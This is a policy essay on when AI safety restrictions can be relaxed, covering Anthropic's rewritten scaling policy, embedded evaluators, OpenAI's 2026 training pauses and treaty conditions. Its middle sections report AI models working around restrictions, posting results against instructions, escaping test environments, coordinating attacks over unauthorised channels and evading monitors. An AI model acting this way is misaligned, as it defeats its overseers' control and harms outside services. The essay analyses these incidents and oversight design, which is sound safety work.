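The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the requirements of the level they had reached. It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

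Anthropic's pause pledge always had an exception, which broadened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, says the 2023 text allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. By May 2025, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous capability level, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The main text still promised to "pause training" until the required security was in place.

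Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in an appendix, but only for "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

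| Situation | What version 3.0 promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have shown strong safety measures | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes an ordinary race, which is when a developer would lose most by pausing and perhaps when a pause is most needed. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The default therefore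 now favours carrying on when the evidence about rivals is unclear, whereas it used to favour a pause.

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use. It added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. The August risk report raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had separate sections for industry-wide recommendations and for commitments that depend on competitors.

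### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's central argument is that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge because of a forecast about its rivals, before the pledge had required it to pause while they went ahead.

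Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed one. In May 2025, the company introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Federal politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to build some safeguards planned for later models on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

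Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He could see no way to have the required security ready by then without a pause that might last years. Anyone at Anthropic who judged that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been asking the company to stop, and Karnofsky says this prospect put pressure on the company's risk assessments. When finding danger has severe consequences, the people looking for it have a reason not to find it. Governments would face the same problem if they lifted restrictions on the condition that inspectors found nothing.

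He also says he doesn't think catastrophic risk from current systems is high, and that no recent change in the risk or in politics prompted the revision. He presents the revision mainly as a way to fix a badly designed policy. That is a reasonable case for changing the rule, but it isn't evidence that the models the rule was meant for will be safe.

### What the critics say

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argues that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Another reader says that withdrawing the pledge broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the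 impression that it had bound itself.

Others suspect a financial motive. One commenter is astonished that so few people mention that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stands to become a billionaire when the company goes public. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* discusses the rewrite alongside a political pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's models. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the Pentagon dispute probably didn't start it, though it may have made the change easier to approve. Anthropic itself cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

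These explanations are hard to separate, because a company that sincerely feared being overtaken by reckless rivals and a company that wanted to protect its share price would both have dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to think that being open about a promise's limits is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, liked the reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits keeps finding reasons to accept small increases in risk.

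Painter's worry also applies to other companies, since each can justify its next step by pointing to the others' latest one. Companies can abandon restraint this way without anyone declaring the acute risk period over.

### Who gains when restrictions end

A developer that is raising money or preparing to list its shares wants investors to believe that no government will stop its work. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion and see a 10 percent chance of a halt long enough to cut that value by 30 percent. A credible announcement that the danger was over would remove an expected loss of $30 billion. These figures are illustrative, but the incentive would be large even if the expected loss were only $3 billion.

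Investors in data centres have a similar motive. A company that borrows $10 billion at 8 percent to build one owes $800 million a year in interest whether or not it uses the chips, which age either way. During a halt to training, it could still earn money by running existing models, so it would lose only part of its income. But lenders who financed the building on the assumption that training runs would keep growing would have good reason to want the halt lifted.

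Governments that see AI as a race gain too, and some officials have played down the danger for years. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. That July, UK AISI criticised research on whether AI models scheme against their users, saying that many studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said this showed that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

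Sacks had a point, because researchers had sometimes steered a model towards bad behaviour by closing off every other option. But if scheming evaluations are too weak to show that models are dangerous, good results on them don't show that models are safe either. An official who wants fewer restrictions can honestly accept the first point and overlook the second.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised AI executives in September 2026 for their "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September, he presented a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The accord acknowledges that companies should not be the only judges of their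 own safety, which is more than Vance conceded in Paris. But it lets the companies decide how much an auditor may see, and a signatory that dismissed its auditor would break no law.

None of these three officials announced that the acute risk period had ended. A government that never accepted there was an emergency can decline to act without declaring it over.

### Who gains when restrictions stay

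Some people benefit from continued alarm. Large developers can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million could not operate. A general slowdown would also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Safety organisations raise money by pointing to danger, and regulators may lose their jobs once the danger ends. Sacks's remark about headlines is an accusation of this kind.

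The two sides have very unequal resources. CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, in an industry worth trillions of dollars. A computer scientist at Brown University told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". So the pressure to relax is probably stronger overall, although the opposite pressure could easily be stronger within a single inspectorate.

But incentives don't explain everything companies do. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea of evaluators. A company that cared only about calming investors would probably not have told them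 that its product was advancing too fast. In its policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which a company hoping to use regulation to hurt those developers would have left out.

A sceptic could answer that Amodei wrote the essay after researchers had left his company with public warnings, and that Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, the one step of the three that need not slow it down. Both the essay and the February rewrite treat restraint as something developers must exercise together, which allows all of them to continue if they never agree.

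### How far to trust an announcement

A listener can allow for a speaker's incentives by estimating how often the speaker would declare safety if the danger had passed, and how often if it hadn't. Suppose the listener starts with a 30 percent belief that AI is safe, and that a developer would announce safety 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 60 percent of the time if it were not.

Out of 1,000 such cases, AI is safe in 300 and unsafe in 700. The developer announces safety in 285 of the safe cases and 420 of the unsafe ones, so a listener who hears the announcement should put the probability that AI is safe at 285 in 705, or 40 percent. An auditor who announces safety in 80 percent of safe cases and 10 percent of unsafe ones would do so in 240 safe cases and 70 unsafe ones. That auditor's announcement would raise the probability to 240 in 310, or 77 percent.

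| Speaker | Declares safety if AI is safe | Declares safety if it is unsafe | Belief after an all-clear | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Independent auditor | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Auditor who sees only what the developer selects | 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| Safety organisation that rarely gives an all-clear | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |

A developer's refusal to declare the acute risk period over is far more informative than a declaration that it has ended, because a developer that gains from reassuring people will seldom hold back without a reason. Anthropic's decision to raise its own risk rating deserves attention for the same reason, since it did not help sales. A safety organisation's warnings barely change the listener's mind, because it would probably issue them anyway, but its all-clear is the most convincing in the table.

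Nobody knows the true rates for any real company or auditor, and people disagree about them. According to a comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote after the rewrite that he had never trusted Anthropic's policy at all. If someone thinks a company would make the same statement whatever the facts, that statement should not change their mind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now regard every laboratory's safety commitments this way.

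Even the independent auditor in the table isn't reliable enough for a decision that governments could not reverse. To raise belief in safety from 30 percent to 95 percent, an auditor who recognises safety 80 percent of the time would have to give a false all-clear in fewer than 2 percent of unsafe cases.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing outside evaluators inside an AI developer is meant to reduce false all-clears by letting them see how the developer trains its models and responds when something goes wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four requirements for such evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish.

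Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator showed how difficult independence is. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two were already business partners, having announced a joint venture group in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, which gives it some freedom, but it would still risk that partnership by publishing bad news.

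METR is a stronger choice. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

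The exception for architecture could be important. OpenAI's looped Transformers may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator who could not learn about or discuss such a design change might not understand why the usual tests had become less reliable.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks get whole teams and examiners have decades of practice behind them, though he still prefers six to none. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR's access depends on a voluntary commitment, and Anthropic has already revised such commitments when circumstances changed.

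OpenAI promised to match the commitment. An earlier pilot review at OpenAI was useful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of AI agents' actions from being monitored. But access to documents is less useful if employees are afraid to explain them. According to CNBC, OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

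Governments could make evaluators more independent by no longer letting companies choose them. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to assign and rotate evaluators, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing the company it assessed. Developers could also agree in advance that if one of them expelled its evaluators, everyone should treat its earlier safety claims as withdrawn. Even with these measures, evaluators inside six American companies could not vouch for any other developer.

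## OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026: lifting emergency measures in stages

OpenAI withdrew one of its models from internal use in 2026 and later restored it. It also twice halted and restarted the training of its most capable models. These decisions were far smaller than a worldwide all-clear, but they show how an organisation lifts emergency measures and what happens when it lifts them too soon.

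### The long-horizon model

The withdrawn model was built to work on open-ended problems for long periods. OpenAI credits it with work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Some staff used it under monitoring until OpenAI stopped access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI did so because the model failed in new ways that its pre-deployment tests had missed. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, while this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it posted results publicly even though OpenAI had told it to report them only on an internal channel.

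Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions. It also rebuilt the monitoring. The old checks covered one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable steps that led to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor.

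OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported seeing no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first, but by then had loosened it to interrupt less work.

Restoring limited access first and loosening controls later is a sensible order, but the evidence behind each step was weak. If the model got past its safeguards once every two months on average, six weeks without an incident would still happen about half the time. OpenAI designed the repairs, ran the tests and judged the results, and it published its account only after restoring access. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue, and the user is probably the person who most wants the task finished.

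OpenAI concludes that limited deployment reveals behaviour that tests miss. This is a good reason to lift measures gradually if people can survive and repair the failures they discover, but a much weaker one if the first serious failure could be an existential catastrophe.

### The August pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and four unnamed services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI found that a research model built only for internal use was mainly responsible, and that the models had been running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them joined the attack.

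OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again through a narrower, more secure route, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks.

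OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives both events as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. The two weeks were over by then, but the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI first wanted to use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and it wanted more evidence of alignment. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August.

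OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, while many other Astra workloads waited. This order lets researchers study a dangerous model before others make it more capable.

OpenAI's conditions for the large run described the kind of evidence it wanted but included no numbers and didn't say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to want the framework to cover training as well as release, since the breach had shown that a model could do harm before release. But outsiders had no fixed standard for checking the restart.

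The outside checks mostly concerned the breach itself, not certifying the repaired environment. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI establish what its models had done, and OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved during the incident. OpenAI published its full incident report on 26 August, so outside experts had two days to study it before the largest run restarted.

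### The September pause

Twenty-three days after that restart, a research model exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training again.

Press reports disagree about when the pause began. A syndicated report published by NDTV gives 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full, gives 20 September. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's longer post of the same day, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, as saying that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also gives 20 September. The 2 September date is probably a misprint.

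Accounts also differ on why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause in its headline to incidents from the summer involving US government websites. Reporters probably connected the two because OpenAI disclosed those incidents on 25 September, only hours before it announced the pause. In October, OpenAI said the escape was the reason.

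OpenAI had meant the environment to be closed, and had built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages where models could practise browsing without touching real sites. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, it had reduced the remaining connections after July but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The isolation OpenAI had strengthened over the summer failed within a month of the largest run's restart. Monitoring worked better, since OpenAI credits a monitor with detecting the escape.

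This time, the published condition for restarting was that OpenAI be confident additional safeguards were in place. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser treningen av de nyeste KI-modellene* adds that the company expected to need further pauses as the technology developed. To gain that confidence, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found the Brotli flaw, as well as weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI repaired what they found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

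OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The agents had reached the live internet, so this means only that every route they found was either hard to exploit or visible to the monitors. The assurance depends heavily on the monitors, and outside evaluators had found faults in them.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including the gap in its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that the two reviewers had not verified the repairs. Frontier training had already been running for three weeks. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity was still finding problems, and the company had told more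 than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

### What stayed in place after 1 October

OpenAI has kept its bar on internet access during frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The document requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The safety cases OpenAI uses to decide whether training can proceed now also include large-scale attacks by its own agents.

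In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing each answer, and Control Room refuses if someone has stopped the task. Every task a model performs as an agent needs an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the models stop until it is working again. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the models running by disabling Control Room.

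OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those improvements. This leaves OpenAI free to restore access on weak evidence, or to keep the restriction after it is no longer useful.

The restriction is also burdensome to maintain. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that fully separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. He doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI is not quite acting alone, since Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's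 announcement. But if either company relaxed its restrictions, the other would have a reason to follow.

### Anthropic's partial restart and its winter delay

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. In a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, then resumed only part of the paused training at first. Like OpenAI, it sorted the work by risk. This makes a pause less disruptive, but it depends on the company classifying the risks correctly, and pre-deployment tests had already missed risks in the long-horizon model.

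A later delay began without any incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Dozens of engineers had moved from increasing capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving.

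Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the announcement, so it accepted a delay when investors had a strong interest in speed. Still, investor pressure may have affected the terms. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors, but Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

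### The elements of a reversible wind-down

A wind-down is reversible if the people who lift a measure can notice a mistake and restore the measure before the mistake does lasting harm. They need to write down their criteria before seeing the results, because otherwise they can decide that whatever evidence they have is enough. They should lift one measure at a time, because if several end together and something goes wrong, nobody can tell which one mattered. Each step has to be followed by an observation period, and the organisation should agree in advance which events will bring the measure back. It also has to keep the staff and tools needed to restore the measure.

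| Element | Long-horizon model | August pause | September pause | Anthropic's winter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria beforehand | None made public | Kinds of evidence, but no thresholds | Confidence in added safeguards | At least six weeks, then satisfactory progress |
| One measure at a time | Yes; limited access, then looser monitoring | Yes; individual workloads, with the largest run last | Partly; training and internal use resumed together, but offline | Not yet tested |
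| Observation period | Several weeks of limited use | Smaller runs before the largest | No fixed period announced | 14 days before a new model helps build others |
| Triggers for return | Monitor can pause a session | Staff pause a task if they can't rule out a serious breach | The same rule, with a central stop system from November | A longer delay if progress falls short |
| Staff and tools kept ready | Rebuilt monitoring | Wider monitoring and security testing | Computing power reserved for continuous attacks on its own defences | Engineers moved to safety work |

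The companies did best on staff and tools and worst on written criteria. As a remedy, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that AI developers agree not to pass a common capability limit until they could monitor their models better. They would decide in advance how to measure progress and what they had to demonstrate before going further. For example, they might have to develop an alternative to searching a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent.

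Progress is difficult to measure. Pachocki suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that developers use different data, and that training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing this score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine measures. His essay is a proposal and doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone else.

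Observation periods are hard to make long enough. OpenAI described the September escape as the first incident of its kind since the July breach, about ten weeks earlier. One interval is not enough to establish a rate, but if such incidents happened every ten weeks on average and the repairs had changed nothing, the chance of seeing none for t weeks would be e^(−t/10).

| Quiet period | Chance of it if nothing has improved |
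|---|---|
| 11 days | 85% |
| 6 weeks | 55% |
| 14 weeks | 25% |
| 30 weeks | 5% |

By this standard, OpenAI would need 30 weeks without an incident after 1 October, until the end of April 2027, before the record alone was good reason to think the repairs had worked. Lifting five measures one at a time, with 30 weeks of observation after each, would take almost three years, and the record would combine data from several generations of models.

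A developer can partly replace waiting by attacking its own defences, because a team of agents can make more attempts to breach them in days than ordinary training would produce in months. This is the best argument for a pause as short as 11 days. But OpenAI can test only with the models it already has, and training is meant to produce stronger ones, which may breach defences that held in testing. UK AISI's Zero Energy network withstood GPT-5.6 Sol but not its successor.

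A trigger is useful only if somebody has to act on it. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but the evaluations continued. The rule OpenAI introduced in August is better. When a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

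However, the rule applies to individual tasks, so OpenAI's managers would still have to judge whether to halt all frontier training again. The monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers. A company under pressure to save money might find that hard to justify after a long period without alarms.

### Why a restart is weaker evidence than an all-clear

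OpenAI explains in its November post that it relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Restarting on those terms means the company thinks it can contain the danger well enough to go on building more capable models, not that it thinks its models are safe. This falls well short of declaring the acute risk period over, and restarting training even brings back step hazard.

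OpenAI also made the decision itself. The company says its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither body is independent of OpenAI. The decision covered only OpenAI and gave no evidence about what other companies or states were training.

The consequences of being wrong also differ. After OpenAI's August restart, a monitor caught an escape. The company could stop its own training without anyone else's consent and use the incident to improve its defences. If governments ended a treaty too early, they might have to negotiate a new one while developers continued training. By then, someone might have released a dangerous open-weight model, which no stop system could recall.

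## A limit on training compute that is raised in steps: how a treaty could end

OpenAI could restart its own training when it chose, but governments that limited AI by treaty would have to agree on when to loosen the limits. Finke's workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the conditions they might write into such a treaty.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree on an upper limit for training compute, much as in MIRI's draft. Some countries that can also develop frontier AI, though less well, stay outside the agreement. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation.

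Under this treaty, meeting a relaxation condition raises the limit, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement permanently. The difference is partly one of degree, because a limit too high for anyone to reach has no practical effect. Finke envisages a series of gradual increases.

### Four tests for a condition

A good condition should be accurate, so that the signatories meet it only when the danger has fallen. It has to stay accurate even when companies try to meet it without reducing the danger and when opponents of AI try to prevent it from being met. It should also be verifiable, so that every signatory can tell from evidence it trusts whether the condition has been met. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving each state a plausible way out if it changes its mind, because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Governments will also have more confidence in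 a condition that has a precedent in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI. Fear makes them more willing to accept intrusive or untried arrangements, and the expected gains make it more valuable to know when they can safely relax.

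Governments do not yet seem to feel that fear. In September 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks said that nobody could verify whether China was keeping an AI commitment, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In November, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Their one specific understanding is that people should be involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that shares Sacks's doubts would put verifiability first.

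### Seven conditions compared

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
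| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A treaty with no relaxation condition could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty by unanimous consent. Finke rates this as moderately accurate because unanimous consent would be some evidence that the danger had fallen, though the treaty might also outlast the danger. (The table rates its precedent as medium, but the paper's text calls it low.)

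A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to verify, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. It can also add to the danger, because developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last years preparing to scale up.

The medium rating for an absence of incidents looks generous. Models under the limit might cause no serious harm simply because they are too weak, and the treaty exists to prevent stronger ones. Even for the permitted models, five years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual chance of catastrophe above about 45 percent.

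The condition would also be hard to define. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The treaty would therefore have to specify how serious an incident must be to count. Somebody who wanted the restrictions to stay could also cause one deliberately.

The creation of a global AI project, one of MIRI's conditions, is easy to observe. But few governments would want to build an organisation that might become more powerful than they are. If the treaty made a particular state's membership of the project a condition, that state could keep everyone else restricted by refusing to join. The project would also need rules for deciding when its own work was safe enough to continue.

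Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. A council of experts might compare the chances of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and recommend ending it once it no longer made much difference. The paper states this rule backwards, which would have governments end an agreement that was still reducing the risk. Governments might hesitate to let a council decide, because they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more cautious than the experts.

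The council could instead judge solutions to narrower technical problems. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, explain its outputs through a complete set of understandable internal features, or build a system that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output.

An experiment that Finke cites shows how a condition of the last kind could fail. Testers together spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, governments would have raised the compute limit based on evidence that the public could quickly overturn. Finke does not recommend any of these technical conditions or consider any of them sufficient alone.

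The ratings do not amount to a recommendation. Suppose we count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and weight the tests 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Progress in preparedness then scores 23 out of 30, and an absence of incidents comes second with 21. If we lower its accuracy rating from medium to low, which Finke's own doubts would justify, the absence of incidents falls to 17 and ties for last place.

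### How states have left earlier treaties

Finke also examines treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None of them specifies when its purpose would be fulfilled and it would therefore end. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years. Its text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, required the parties to meet at least a year before the term ended to consider a five-year extension. Either could leave at six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet Union ceased to exist long before the 15 years were over, and Russia and the United States went on to negotiate new agreements. The 2002 Moscow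 Treaty, whose text Outlook India reproduced, let either side leave at three months' notice without giving a reason.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, had no end date but included a similar exit clause. The United States used that clause to withdraw in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Finke's withdrawal clause for AI is meant for the same situation, in which a threat from outside the treaty leads a party to leave.

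The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, shows how a state can exploit a notice period. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), its drafters took the exit clause from an earlier treaty on nuclear tests and added further requirements. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and reversed its decision before the period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that the earlier notice still counted and that it didn't need to give a new one.

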